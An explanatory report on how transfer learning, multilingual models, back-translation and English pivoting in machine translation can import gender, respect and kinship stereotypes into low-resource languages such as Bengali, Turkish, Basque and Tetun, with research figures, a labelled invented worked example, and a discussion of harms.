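# How machine translation for low-resource languages can import stereotypes from high-resource languages

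## How low-resource translation borrows from high-resource languages

Current machine translation systems learn from examples, and the most useful examples are parallel data, which are sentences paired with their translations. English, French and a few dozen other languages have millions of such pairs. Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have almost none, so systems trained only on those pairs translate badly. To improve them, developers borrow parameters, data or internal representations (the lists of numbers that stand for words and sentences inside a model) from languages with plenty of text. This borrowing is called transfer.

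Transfer is a large part of why translation systems now cover hundreds of languages, but it can also carry assumptions from one language to another. If the English text used to train a system mostly pairs doctors with "he", the system may use "he" when it translates a sentence about a doctor from a language with genderless pronouns, even if the sentence doesn't indicate the doctor's gender. An imported stereotype is a social association that transfer introduces into a translation and that is absent from both the source sentence and the low-resource language's own usage. There are several methods of transfer, and they differ in what they carry between languages.

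### What the label "low-resource" measures

A low-resource language is one with little digital text, especially translated text, for training models. A language can be low-resource even if it has many speakers. Bengali has roughly 285 million speakers according to *Structural Silence* (Roy and Roy, 2026), or 337 million according to *ChatGPT Perpetuates Gender Bias in Machine Translation and Ignores Non-Gendered Pronouns* (Ghosh and Caliskan, 2023). Either count makes it one of the most widely spoken languages in the world, yet it makes up less than 0.5% of web content, while English makes up about half. *Structural Silence* also compares 30 billion tokens of Bengali with 2 trillion tokens of English, about 67 times as many (tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes). The two figures come from different collections, so the ratio is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

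Researchers do not agree on what makes a language low-resource. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) reviewed 150 papers that use the term and found that the most common criterion was a lack of data, though some papers used the number of native speakers or a lack of software tools. In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) sorted languages into six classes, numbered 0 to 5, by how much plain text and how many labelled datasets each had. The bottom class contained 2,191 languages, 88% of the total, and the top class contained seven. Bengali was in class 3, among languages with a strong web presence but too few labelled datasets.

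Machine translation researchers usually measure a language's resources by counting parallel sentences. *No Language Left Behind* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2022), Meta's project to build one translation model for about 200 languages, classified languages with fewer than one million sentence pairs as low-resource. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), a later and much broader Meta project, kept that threshold and added others. It classifies a language as high-resource above 50 million pairs, mid-resource from one million to 50 million, low-resource from 40,000 to one million, extremely low-resource from 1,000 to 40,000, and zero-resource below 1,000. The 40,000 threshold corresponds to a Bible translation plus at least one other source, and translation quality changes noticeably around it.

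By these counts Bengali has arguably left the low-resource group. *Not Low-Resource Anymore* (2020) presented a corpus of 2.75 million Bengali–English sentence pairs, and Costa-jussà and colleagues list the language as high-resource. Yet *Advancing Bangla Machine Translation Through Informal Datasets* (2025) still describes it as commonly considered low-resource, mostly because it lacks good parallel data, especially for everyday informal language. This disagreement limits how far one can generalise. Ghosh and Caliskan studied Bengali, Farsi, Malay, Tagalog, Thai and Turkish as low-resource languages, but Costa-jussà and colleagues list all six as high-resource. Turkish has far less text than English but still more than Wolof or Mískito, so a result for Turkish may not hold for those languages.

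### Starting from a parent model

A classic neural translation system has an encoder, which turns the source sentence into lists of numbers, and a decoder, which produces the translation from them one word at a time. Everything the system has learned is stored in its parameters, which normally start at random values. In *Transfer Learning for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, Zoph, Yuret and colleagues (2016) instead trained a parent model on French–English data with 300 million English tokens, copied its parameters into a child model, and continued training the child on a small dataset for translating Hausa, Turkish, Uzbek or Urdu into English. The smallest dataset, for Urdu, had 200,000 English tokens.

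The parent and child models both translate into English, so the parent's English word representations are copied to the child unchanged. The parent has no representations for Uzbek words, so each Uzbek word starts with the representation of a randomly chosen French word, and later training corrects the mismatches.

Zoph and colleagues measured the effect in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's word sequences match those in a human reference translation.

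| Into English from | BLEU without transfer | BLEU with transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 16.8 | 21.3 |
| Turkish | 11.4 | 17.0 |
| Uzbek | 10.7 | 14.4 |
| Urdu | 5.2 | 13.8 |

The average gain is 5.6 BLEU points, and Urdu, which had the least data, gained the most. Developers accept the side effects of transfer for gains like these, because a system that scores 5 BLEU is close to useless even without those side effects.

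They also tested what the child model inherits from its parent. For Uzbek, they replaced the French–English parent with an English language model that had seen no French and no translations. This raised the score from 10.7 to 12.9, compared with 14.4 for the full parent. More than half of the benefit was therefore available from English alone, through knowledge of which words tend to follow which and what an English sentence looks like. In another test, they varied which parameters could change during the child's training. The best setting kept the English word representations frozen at the parent's values (15.0 BLEU on the Uzbek development data, against 13.7 when all parameters could change), so the child takes much of its English from the parent. This suggests that the child could also inherit stereotypes, since models learn habits about "he" and "she" from English text, but the experiments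 measured only translation quality.

A related parent language helps somewhat. On a deliberately small Spanish–English dataset, Zoph and colleagues got 16.4 BLEU with no parent, 29.8 with a German–English parent and 31.0 with a French–English one. Later work by Kocmi and Bojar, which the *Survey of Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2021) summarises, found that the strength of the parent mattered most and that unrelated languages could work well. A developer who looks only at quality therefore has reason to choose whichever parent has the most data, without considering whether its speakers share any social conventions with speakers of the child language.

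### One model for many languages

In *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016) trained a single model on many language pairs at once, rather than separate parent and child models. They changed only the data, adding an artificial token to the start of each source sentence to specify the output language. All the languages share an encoder, a decoder and a vocabulary of about 32,000 word pieces. Part of the motive was practical, since 100 languages would need roughly 10,000 models if each pair and direction had its own. But sharing also forces the model to generalise across languages, and Johnson and colleagues observed that pairs with little data improve significantly when they train alongside pairs with a lot.

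Sharing one model across languages lowers translation quality for some of them. In one experiment, combining 12 language pairs in a single model reduced average quality by between 2.5% and 5.6% compared with separate models, with smaller losses in larger shared models. The balance of training data also matters. Repeating sentences from the language pair with less data until both pairs have the same number improves translation for that pair but worsens it for the other.

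The borrowing also includes the vocabulary, the set of tokens into which a model splits text. Standard methods for splitting text were developed around Latin-script languages and tend to break other scripts into smaller pieces. In an illustrative example from Roy and Roy, the phrase "list index out of range" takes 5 tokens in English and its Bengali equivalent takes 13. A model therefore has to build Bengali meanings from smaller pieces, and it has fewer sentences to learn from.

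*No Language Left Behind* extended the shared model to 202 languages. Its largest version has 54.5 billion parameters in a mixture-of-experts design, which runs only some blocks of the network for any given input. Because human translations were scarce, Costa-jussà and colleagues mined the web for more. They used a sentence encoder to place sentences from many languages in one numerical space, then paired those that lay close together. They report a 44% improvement in BLEU over the previous best system.

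Alastruey and colleagues found that their system translates some languages with fewer than 1,000 parallel sentences about as well as languages with many more. After examining the cases by hand, they suspect that these languages closely resemble some high-resource language and benefit from its data. If they are right, a system can translate a language well by relying almost entirely on another language's data, and nearly everything it has learned about usage then comes from that other language.

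### Pivoting and zero-shot translation

Few collections of parallel text pair two low-resource languages directly. Systems have traditionally handled this by pivoting, which means translating into a bridge language and then from that language into the target. The bridge is usually English, because most other languages have parallel data with English. Pivoting takes twice as long, and the second step carries over any errors from the first. Translating through English can also specify a gender that the source left open, or drop a level of respect that the source expressed.

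In zero-shot translation, a shared model translates directly between two languages that never appeared as a pair in its training data. Johnson and colleagues trained a model on English–Portuguese and English–Spanish data, in both directions, and then tested it on Portuguese to Spanish. It scored 24.75 BLEU, well short of the 30.91 they got by translating through English. Adding a modest amount of real Portuguese–Spanish data, about a tenth of what their dedicated model used, raised the shared model's score to 31.77, slightly above the dedicated model's 31.50. For Spanish to Japanese, two unrelated languages, the zero-shot score was 9.14, against 18.00 for translating through English. These are well-resourced languages and the figures are ten years old, so they illustrate the technique and its early loss of quality better than they describe any current product.

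Zero-shot translation does not go through an intermediate English sentence, but English may still influence the result. In the Portuguese–Spanish case, all the training data had English on one side. Johnson and colleagues plotted their models' internal states and found that sentences with the same meaning in English, Japanese and Korean clustered together, which hints at some shared representation. In a Portuguese-to-Spanish model, however, many zero-shot sentences fell in a separate region, and their translations tended to be worse.

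English is often the starting point for human translators too. Several of the collections used in *Omnilingual MT* consist of English sentences that people translated into 100 or more smaller languages. Alastruey and colleagues point out that English is not always the best language to pair with a smaller one. In many communities, the fluent speakers of the local language are older people whose second language is the country's official language, so the project pairs Mískito and K'iche' with Spanish.

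### Synthetic parallel data

Nearly every written language has more plain text than translated text. Back-translation uses the plain text to create more translated text. For example, to train an English-to-Bengali system, a developer can collect Bengali sentences that people wrote, run them through an existing Bengali-to-English system, and pair each machine-made English sentence with its Bengali original. The new system then trains on these pairs as if they were ordinary parallel data. The errors in the pairs are mostly in the English input, and the Bengali output is text that people wrote.

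Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, introduced back-translation for neural systems and gained 2.1 to 3.4 BLEU on Turkish to English. The human-written text they added was in English, the target language. Back-translation gives a system that translates into English more English usage to imitate, while it gives a system that translates into a low-resource language more of that language's own usage. These two uses have opposing implications for imported associations.

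The technique is now routinely used on a very large scale. The training mix for *Omnilingual MT* includes about 135 million back-translated sentences in more than 2,000 languages. It also includes about 600 million sentences from Bible translations in some 1,600 languages, because the Bible has been translated into so many languages and its verses are easy to align. Alastruey and colleagues acknowledge that biblical language is often old and formal, and that a model that learned to write from it produces a very unnatural style.

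### General language models as translators

The newest kind of borrowing starts from a general language model, which learned to predict text from an enormous and heavily English collection. Such models can translate without being deliberately trained to. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) attributes this ability to bilingual passages scattered through web text, often a sentence labelled with its language and followed by its translation. In 2023 general models still translated less well than dedicated systems, above all for low-resource languages. That comparison is now dated, partly because many dedicated systems are now general models with extra training. Extra training on text in one particular language is usually called language adaptation. *Omnilingual MT* similarly adapts Meta's Llama 3 to more than 2,000 languages together, using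 at most 50,000 web documents for each.

Translation systems in 2026 vary widely in how many languages they cover. *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) lists open translation models built on general models, including Tower+, which handles 27 languages, Hunyuan-MT, which handles 33, and Google's TranslateGemma, which handles 55. Google Translate offered 249 languages and varieties in November 2026, 110 of which it had added in 2024 with the help of PaLM 2, one of Google's general models. *Omnilingual MT*, a research system from March 2026, translates from 1,600 languages and into about 1,200.

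Those last two numbers differ because general models can often understand a small language but fail to write it faithfully, as Alastruey and colleagues found. Their own system narrows the gap, and its versions with 1 to 8 billion parameters match or beat a general model with 70 billion. But by their measure, it understands only a little over 400 languages well enough. As a result, much of the practical use of machine translation for the smallest languages is translating from them into English or another large language. This is also the direction in which models have had the most training in filling gaps in the output.

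### What a grammar makes a speaker state

Gaps arise because speakers must specify different things in different languages. The Bengali sentence *shey ekjon daktar* means "that person is a doctor". It doesn't indicate the person's gender, since the pronoun *shey* is used for any third person. An ordinary English translation needs a pronoun, which could be "he", "she" or "they". Ghosh and Caliskan consider "they are a doctor" the accurate translation, but in their 2023 tests ChatGPT tended to choose a gendered pronoun based on the occupation.

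Inside a decoder the choice is a matter of probability. At each step the system computes

p(next word | source sentence, words written so far)

and, in the simplest case, writes the word with the highest value. For the first word of this translation the pronoun in the source favours neither "he" nor "she". The ranking then depends on what the parameters have absorbed from other sentences about doctors. Where the parameters came from a French–English parent, or from a general model that read mostly English, the ranking may well have come from there too.

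Linguists sort languages by where gender shows up. In a grammatical gender language, nouns belong to classes and other words must agree with them. In Hindi, the sun is masculine and a river is feminine, and verbs change to match. For people, the class usually follows the person's gender, so a Spanish speaker has to choose between *médico* and *médica* for a doctor. English has no such classes, but it has gendered pronouns and a few pairs like "actor" and "actress". Genderless languages, such as Basque, Turkish and Bengali, have neither grammatical gender nor gendered pronouns.

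The term is slightly overstated, since Bengali speakers can express gender when they want to, and some nouns come in pairs, such as *shikkhok* for a male teacher and *shikkhika* for a female one. As in many languages, the masculine form is the base and the feminine is derived from it. Ghosh and Caliskan describe a growing movement over the past decade to use the base form for people who are nonbinary or whose gender is unknown. If a translation system is trained on older text, most examples of that form in its training data will be masculine.

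Languages can require speakers to mark register as well as gender. Register is the level of formality or respect that a word, pronoun or verb form expresses, and Bengali marks it in ways that English does not. *Shey* and *o* can refer to anyone, while *teeni* refers to a person to whom the speaker shows respect. In direct address, Bengali speakers choose between *apni*, *tumi* and *tui*, which run from respectful to intimate. English uses "you" for all three, whether the speaker means one person or several. Because of these differences, Alastruey and colleagues gave their human translators whole paragraphs instead of single sentences, with notes on who was speaking and in what register. They write that even proficient translators make mistakes without the information in such notes.

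Kinship terms work the same way. A Bengali speaker calls a mother's brother *mama* and a father's younger brother *kaka*, where English has "uncle" for both. Translation into English loses this distinction, so a person or system translating "uncle" back into Bengali has to choose which term to use.

The direction of translation therefore determines which detail is lost and which the system must invent. Translating "She is a doctor" into Bengali loses the doctor's gender unless another word conveys it. The system must also choose between the pronouns *shey* and *teeni*, which express different levels of respect, though the English sentence doesn't indicate how much respect the speaker has for the doctor. The decoder ranks the two pronouns by the same kind of probability it uses to rank "he" and "she" when translating into English.

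## Telling an imported stereotype from other errors, and what harm it does

When a system translates the Bengali sentence about a doctor as "he is a doctor", the "he" may have several causes. The system may have learned the association between doctors and men from English text. It may write "he" for everyone, including nurses. Or the association may already exist in Bengali, because Bengali speakers may also picture doctors as men. Each cause needs a different fix, and a developer who replaces the parent model wastes a training run if the parent didn't cause the error.

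An output counts as an imported stereotype if it meets four conditions:

1. The source sentence leaves the matter open or states the opposite.
2. The translation adds a social association, such as a link between an occupation and a gender.
3. The association differs from usage in the low-resource language or among the people who speak it.
4. The association weakens when developers remove the transfer, or change the language it comes from.

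Someone who reads both languages can check the first two on a single sentence. Comparing the translation with local usage requires evidence about a community, and establishing a link to transfer requires a second system, so one translation is not enough for either.

An earlier version of this idea is "stereotype leakage". According to *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025), Cao and colleagues gave this name in 2024 to stereotypes from one language influencing a multilingual model's output in another. However, *Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?* (2024) compared models trained on one language with models trained on several, using the same amount of text, and found the multilingual ones less biased in all five languages tested. Those were general models for well-resourced European languages, and the tests did not involve translation, but the results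 are reason enough to measure the effect of transfer instead of assuming it.

### Errors that resemble an imported stereotype

A masculine default is the error easiest to confuse with a stereotype, because both produce male doctors. But in occupations that people associate with women, such as nursing, a pure masculine default still produces men, while a stereotype produces women. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, measured the default directly. They took English sentences about people at work, replaced "he" and "she" with "they", and had three related models translate them into Italian, which needs a gendered noun. Of the nouns whose gender could be detected, between 75% and 86% were masculine.

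Real systems both stereotype and default to the masculine. In another of their examples, ChatGPT translated "housekeeper" with the feminine *la governante* although the English sentence referred to the housekeeper as "he". A masculine default could not explain this error, in which a stereotype overrode the source. The mixture varies by system and language. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) found that translations from Basque into Spanish and French favoured masculine forms even for jobs held mostly by women, according to Basque labour statistics.

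Sometimes a translation drops a detail and adds nothing. Turkish has no everyday single word for "brother" or "sister", only *kardeş* (sibling), to which a speaker can add "male" or "female". In *Examining Covert Gender Bias*, Ciora, Iren and Alikhani (2021) used four commercial systems to translate English sentences about brothers, sisters and other relatives into Turkish. Google Translate turned "my sister is a soccer player" into the Turkish for "my female sibling is a soccer player", but translated "my brother is a soccer player" as "my sibling is a soccer player". Across all the systems, 47.7% of translations about men left out the gender, compared with 25% of those about women.

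Each Turkish sentence is accurate by itself, and the imbalance appears only when someone compares the two. The systems may have learned it from Turkish, although an import from English also seems plausible. Linguistic research cited by Ciora and colleagues describes the same habit among Turkish speakers, who tend to say "girl child" for a girl and just "child" for a boy.

That is the difficulty with any stereotype that the community itself holds. Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, looked at how Google Translate chose "he" or "she" for occupations in Hungarian, which has genderless pronouns. They compared its choices with the Hungarian census and also with a survey in which 1,000 Hungarians rated 100 occupations as masculine or feminine. Judged by the survey, the system picked the wrong pronoun for 20% of those occupations. Judged by the census,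 it was wrong for 30%. So some translations that misdescribe the Hungarian workforce describe Hungarian opinion rather well, and such an output fails the comparison with local usage however unfair it may be. (Only a fifth of the respondents said they had gone by the actual numbers of men and women in the job.)

Finally, a program that counts gendered forms can record ordinary translation errors as bias. *Ertzain* is Basque for an officer of the Basque police. In the tests by Murillo and colleagues, one system often translated it into Spanish as *la Ertzaintza*, a feminine noun that means the police force itself. This wrong word, rather than an imported belief about policewomen, gave the system the highest score in the Spanish results for over-producing feminine forms.

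### Why the origin is hard to establish

Farkas and Németh also compared the pronouns with employment in the United States, because people could have written the training texts in Hungarian or English. Google Translate first learned from United Nations and European Parliament documents, probably written mostly in English, but it has also used data from its users since 2014. The pronouns did not match the majority gender for 35% of occupations by Hungarian figures and 44% of occupational categories by American ones. This difference does not establish that the associations are Hungarian, because the American comparison covered only 239 categories against 485 in the Hungarian census, and a doctor or a nurse may fit the same stereotype in both countries.

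*EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison, has the same problem. It tested 24 language models in English and 29 other European languages. In every model and across the languages, the strongest stereotypes were that women are beautiful, empathetic and neat and that men are leaders, strong, tough and professional. English may have spread these associations to the other 29 languages inside the models, or speakers of all 30 languages may hold them. The test cannot distinguish these explanations. Rowe and colleagues built it by translating an existing set of 16 stereotypes, so it also could not find one that exists only in, say, Maltese. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reviews other multilingual tests and reports that behaviour varies across languages, with no single pattern.

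Agreement between languages is therefore weak evidence of import. Disagreement with local statistics is only somewhat better evidence, since it shows that the association doesn't fit the community but not how it got into the model. Finding that out requires changing the transfer and observing the effect.

### Why the direction matters

A "he" in an English translation isn't by itself a sign of a borrowed stereotype. If a Bengali-to-English system is trained from random values on Bengali–English sentence pairs, with no parent model or added English text, there is no transfer in any reasonable sense. Its decoder can still learn to write "he" for doctors from the English half of those pairs. Removing transfer might therefore leave the association in place, though transfer can strengthen it by adding more English.

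Translation into a low-resource language such as Bengali is different, because English text contains no examples of how Bengali speakers choose between the ordinary pronoun *shey* and the respectful *teeni*. If the output follows a pattern that Bengali writers do not, the more likely sources are parameters that the model shares between languages, or Bengali training text that people or machines translated from English.

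Ghosh and Caliskan found a possible case of an imported stereotype. They asked ChatGPT to translate pairs of English sentences, such as "He is a teacher" and "She is a teacher", covering ten occupations that have separate masculine and feminine nouns in Bengali. ChatGPT chose the right noun every time, but for all ten occupations it used the respectful pronoun *teeni* for the man and the ordinary pronoun *shey* for the woman. The English sentences express no difference in respect, so the translation added one. It is unclear whether that difference came from English, because Ghosh and Caliskan didn't measure whether Bengali writers favour men in the same way, and there is no version of ChatGPT trained without English to compare it with.

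Translation into the smaller language also matters because people use it. *Low-resource Machine Translation* (Merx, Correia and colleagues, 2024) examined 100,000 requests to tetun.org, a volunteer-run translation service for Tetun, the most spoken language of Timor-Leste. Tetun was the target in 70.6% of requests, and English to Tetun alone made up 46.7%. Systems for the very smallest languages are mostly useful for translating out of them, but Tetun has about a million native speakers, official status and a place in schools, and many of the users appear to be students doing homework. The developers built the service by further training a multilingual model on Tetun–English pairs, and it translates Portuguese and Indonesian by way of English. Every Tetun sentence it produces comes from a system built by transfer. Merx and colleagues studied demand and did not look for stereotypes.

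### A worked example

In this invented example, a genderless language is spoken in a region where women run most of the market stalls. A developer writes 100 sentences about traders and 100 about nurses, none of which indicates the person's gender, and translates them into English with two systems. Both systems learned from the same sentence pairs, but one started from a French–English parent model and the other from random values. Because the sentences vary in wording, a system may use "she" in some translations and "he" in the rest.

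| Invented figures | Traders | Nurses |
|---|---|---|
| "She", system without transfer | 40 of 100 | 65 of 100 |
| "She", system with transfer | 10 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Women in local employment | 70% | 55% |

The system with transfer falls 60 points short of the local share of women among traders. Only 30 of those points can be attributed to transfer, because the system without it is already 30 points short. The rest has some other cause, perhaps the English half of the sentence pairs. For nurses, transfer accounts for 25 of the 35 points by which the final system exceeds the local share. A developer who compared only the final system with the employment figures would have attributed all 60 points for traders to the parent model, twice its real effect.

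The two occupations also separate a stereotype from a masculine default. With transfer, "she" appears in 100 of the 200 translations, and without it in 105, so the overall preference for "he" has hardly changed. What has changed is the distance between nurses and traders:

(90 − 10) − (65 − 40) = 55 points

If the parent had only strengthened a masculine default, "she" would have become rarer by about the same amount for both occupations, and this figure would be near zero. A test on traders alone could not have ruled out that explanation.

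Some of the difference could be luck. With 100 sentences per occupation, a change of 25 or 30 points has a margin of error of roughly 11 points either way, and more if the sentences closely resemble one another. Two training runs of the same design can also differ, so the developer should train each system several times. A system without transfer may translate so badly that some outputs contain no usable pronoun. The developer should count those outputs separately, since even with capable models, Manna and colleagues could not automatically detect a gender in 9% to 13% of translations.

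Testing other parent models would help narrow down the cause. If translations use "she" for traders again when the parent was trained on another language pair, with texts in which women often trade, then the parent's training data matters. If every parent that translates into English produces the same shift, the common cause is more likely English itself.

This example uses local employment figures as its reference distribution, the outside data against which a tester compares a system's choices. These figures are a crude guide, because a system that always gives the same pronoun for the same occupation can't match a workforce that is 70% women. Farkas and Németh allow for this by comparing the system with the best possible one of that kind. For traders, the best system always writes "she", which misrepresents the 30% who are men, while a system that always writes "he" misrepresents the 70%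 who are women. Their bias score is the excess error divided by the unavoidable error, so the system that always writes "he" scores (70 − 30) / 30, or about 1.3, and the best possible system scores 0.

Even a crude guide such as employment data may be missing. Ghosh and Caliskan found no public employment data for Bengal or Bangladesh comparable to the American figures, and built their main list from the 50 most common occupations in the United States. Job figures also don't show how people talk. If local speakers described traders as men despite the women at the stalls, transfer would still have caused the shift toward "he", but the shift would have brought the system closer to local usage, so it would not be an imported stereotype.

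### Misrepresentation and worse service

*Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (2024) distinguishes two harms that a system can do by offering only one of several valid translations. Representational harm comes from how the default translation portrays a group, for instance by implying that engineers are men. Quality-of-service harm falls on the user who needed a different form and didn't get it. The same error can cause both. If a system translates sentences about male mechanics correctly but turns female mechanics into men, it reinforces a stereotype and works less well for women, as *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Adversarial Learning* (2022) points out.

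Misrepresentation can affect people who never used the system. Ghosh and Chatterjee (2024), in *Misgendering and Assuming Gender in Machine Translation when Working with Low-Resource Languages*, imagine a Bengali novel whose female doctor becomes a man in the English translation, so the novelist has to add clues to keep foreign readers from being misled. They are also concerned about people who are neither men nor women, whom Bengali pronouns can describe but a choice between "he" and "she" leaves out. When translating from English to Bengali, ChatGPT turned the "they" of "they are a doctor" into a plural for all 50 occupations that Ghosh and Caliskan tried, which is ungrammatical and also erases these people. Ghosh and Chatterjee add that such errors may end up online and become training data for later systems. This is plausible, especially for a language with little other text to dilute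 the errors, but they argue it without measuring it.

Worse service is easier to measure. In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) asked 74 professional translators and 14 Italian high-school students to correct Google Translate's output from English into Italian, Spanish or German. The sentences came from Wikipedia biographies and TED talks, and all required a gendered translation. For each sample of 250 sentences, some participants corrected each output to refer to a woman, and others corrected the same output to refer to a man. Every participant made both kinds of correction, but none saw the same sentence twice or knew the purpose of the study.

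Across the six samples, the feminine versions took an average of 2 hours 27 minutes to edit, and the masculine ones 1 hour 8 minutes. Participants changed 221 of the 250 sentences to make them feminine and 64 to make them masculine, and the feminine versions needed about three times as much editing. The time gap was smallest where the English already stated the gender, though the feminine version still took 36% longer. It was widest for biographies that left gender open, where the German feminine version took 2 hours 12 minutes and the masculine one 30 minutes.

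Savoldi and colleagues then calculated the cost of this work. For the Italian samples that professionals corrected, a rate based on the amount of editing came to €202.63 for the feminine text and €177.30 for the masculine, so the customer pays 14% more for the feminine text. At a flat rate per word, both cost €177.30, and the translator is not paid for the extra editing.

The study's three target languages and English are all well resourced. Its sentences were chosen to contain gender, so the gap would be smaller in an ordinary document. The cause seems to be mainly a masculine default, and the study had no system without transfer for comparison, so it measures the harm from gender errors in general, not from imported ones. Its figures don't apply to translation into a genderless language, where there may be no feminine ending to fix. When Murillo and colleagues translated masculine and feminine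 versions of the same Spanish and English sentences into Basque, most differences in quality were small and could have been due to chance. Women probably bear a similar burden when Basque or Bengali is translated into Spanish, but its size is unknown.

### Biased translation or none

Ghosh and Caliskan think it is a mistake to treat these errors as technical faults. They argue that so much text exists in English, French and Spanish, and so little in other languages, largely because empire spread those three languages and many careers now require them. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (2020) reports that colonial governments imprisoned authors who wrote novels in their own languages. The companies that build translation systems work mainly in English, and they decide which text a model learns from and what counts as a good translation. When a system translates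 a genderless pronoun as "he", it draws on context from outside the sentence, and Ghosh and Caliskan argue that this context carries colonial ideas of what men and women do. They think better data alone will not solve the problem, because the same history made the data scarce.

The account of who holds the power is persuasive, but the claim about where the gender roles come from is weaker. Ghosh and Caliskan themselves write that the association of women with cooking and housework appears in societies everywhere and may be as old as human history. If so, Bengali speakers did not need English to acquire it. Their tests can't show where the roles came from, for the reasons already given. But part of the argument holds even if every stereotype turns out to be local, because Bengali grammar lets a speaker leave gender unstated, and the translation states it anyway without Bengali speakers having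 had any part in that decision.

Having no translation also shuts people out. For *No Language Left Behind*, Costa-jussà and colleagues interviewed 44 speakers of 36 low-resource languages. A Tigrinya speaker described language as a barrier to education and jobs, and said that fewer than 20% of people in Ethiopia had internet access and that poor translation limited what even they could use. Another interviewee wanted a reasonably usable tool, not a perfect one. Most of the 44 were immigrants in the United States and Europe, 17 worked in technology, and the interviewers were building a translation system, so the interviews are not a representative survey of the people with most at stake. The Tetun logs are better evidence of need. Until Google added Tetun in June 2024, tetun.org was the only widely available translation tool for the language, and it had more than 70,000 users a month. Weighted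 by length, about a third of the text they submitted concerned science and about a quarter concerned health. A student who needs a biology chapter in Tetun would gain little if a developer withheld the service until it handled pronouns fairly.

Still, the reply justifies offering translation, not leaving its defaults alone. Ghosh and Caliskan don't call for withdrawing translation either. They praise the open data of *No Language Left Behind*, want first-language speakers to help build the training texts, and want systems to ask the user when a sentence lacks the necessary context. The reply is also weaker when translations are poor. A Bhojpuri speaker told Costa-jussà and colleagues that correcting a commercial system's output took longer than translating by hand, and others had lost trust in the tools after seeing crude or toxic translations. People who can't read the other language are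 worse off, since they can't tell when a system has added a "he".

Speakers can also build and judge the systems themselves. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* describes a project in which speakers of African languages, some without formal scientific training, contributed and evaluated translation benchmarks for more than 30 languages. This puts people who would recognise a foreign assumption in a position to reject it, but it doesn't eliminate transfer, as the volunteers behind tetun.org also started from a borrowed multilingual model.

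## Choosing a bridge language or a direct route

The developers of tetun.org translate Portuguese into Tetun through English, and *Mitigating Language Barriers in Education* (2025) describes this practice as common among commercial translators. A developer who has no parallel data for a language pair can either pivot through a bridge language or have a shared model translate directly (zero-shot). Developers usually choose based on speed and overall quality. But the bridge sentence can leave out something that the source stated, and the model translating it into the target language then has to fill the gap from patterns in its training data.

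### How a bridge erases a distinction

An Italian woman who felt left out says *mi sentivo esclusa*, and a man says *mi sentivo escluso*. In an example from *Gender Lost In Translation* (Cabrera and Niehues, 2023), both sentences become "I felt alienated" in English. French needs a gender again, *isolée* for a woman or *isolé* for a man, but the English sentence doesn't show which is right.

A system that always gives the same output for the same input will write the same French sentence for both speakers, so it must be wrong about one of them. If half the speakers are women, it can be right at most half the time, however good its French is. Cabrera and Niehues point out that random guessing would split evenly between the genders, so any other split reflects something the model learned. The model may have learned a masculine default or, if the sentence mentions a job, a stereotype that the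 Italian ending would have overridden.

Translating through English can also lose politeness. *Charles Translator* (Popel, Poláková and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Czech woman who says she is ill and politely asks, "And you?" Czech and Ukrainian both mark the speaker's gender here, and both have a formal and an informal "you", but going through English produced a Ukrainian sentence in which a man spoke informally. Another Czech question, about medicine, became a question about narcotics because the English word "drugs" covers both. Popel and colleagues built a direct Czech–Ukrainian system that avoids these errors, but they give examples and no counts. In a similar, older example from *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2020), Google Translate turned a Bulgarian woman's "I am happy" into the French masculine *heureux*,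 probably because it used English as a bridge.

The loss does little damage when the target language doesn't express the lost information. Cabrera and Niehues consider the loss of gender harmless, for example, when the target is a genderless language such as Hungarian. But a richly gendered bridge language can force a choice that the source left open. If the Bengali sentence about the doctor went through Spanish, the doctor would have to become *médico* or *médica* before the English translation could use "they".

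### Respect levels and kinship terms

Bengali and Hindi both have three levels of "you". Their grammar and the Czech example suggest that an English bridge would merge these levels. *XFORMAL* (2021) tested a related case by translating English sentences into another language and back. Formal sentences mostly stayed formal, while informal ones became slightly more formal. Because the sentences started and ended in English, the test doesn't show what an English bridge does between two languages that both mark respect.

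Translating kinship terms through English loses detail, as with the Bengali words for uncles. Northern Sami and Hindi each have separate words for a father's elder brother, a father's younger brother and a mother's brother. A direct system could match them one to one, but an English bridge would merge all three into "uncle".

Tests of translation out of English have found errors in sibling terms. In December 2021, Khishigsuren, Bella and colleagues gave Google Translate the sentence "My brother is three years younger than me", as they report in *Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons* (2022). Only the Russian translation was correct. The Hungarian, Japanese, Korean and Mongolian translations all used a word for an elder brother, and the Korean word also implied that the speaker was male. *Lexical Diversity in Kinship Across Languages and Dialects* (2023) reports the opposite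 error in Javanese, where Google Translate used the word for a younger sibling to translate "my sister is ten years older than me". In all these cases, Google Translate chose the wrong word even though the English sentence stated which sibling was older.

A bridge language could preserve the relation by spelling it out, as in "my father's elder brother". But Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Recognized but Not Produced*, found that current models often fail to use the right kinship term even then. They asked five open models to write birthday greetings and wedding invitations in Hindi, Tamil or Korean to relatives whom the English prompt described exactly. The best model, GLM-5.1, used an accepted kinship term in 72% of its messages. The worst, Llama 3.3 70B, did so in 24%, partly because it never wrote Korean in Korean script. GPT-OSS-120B picked the right term from four options 91% of the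 time but produced it only 36% of the time.

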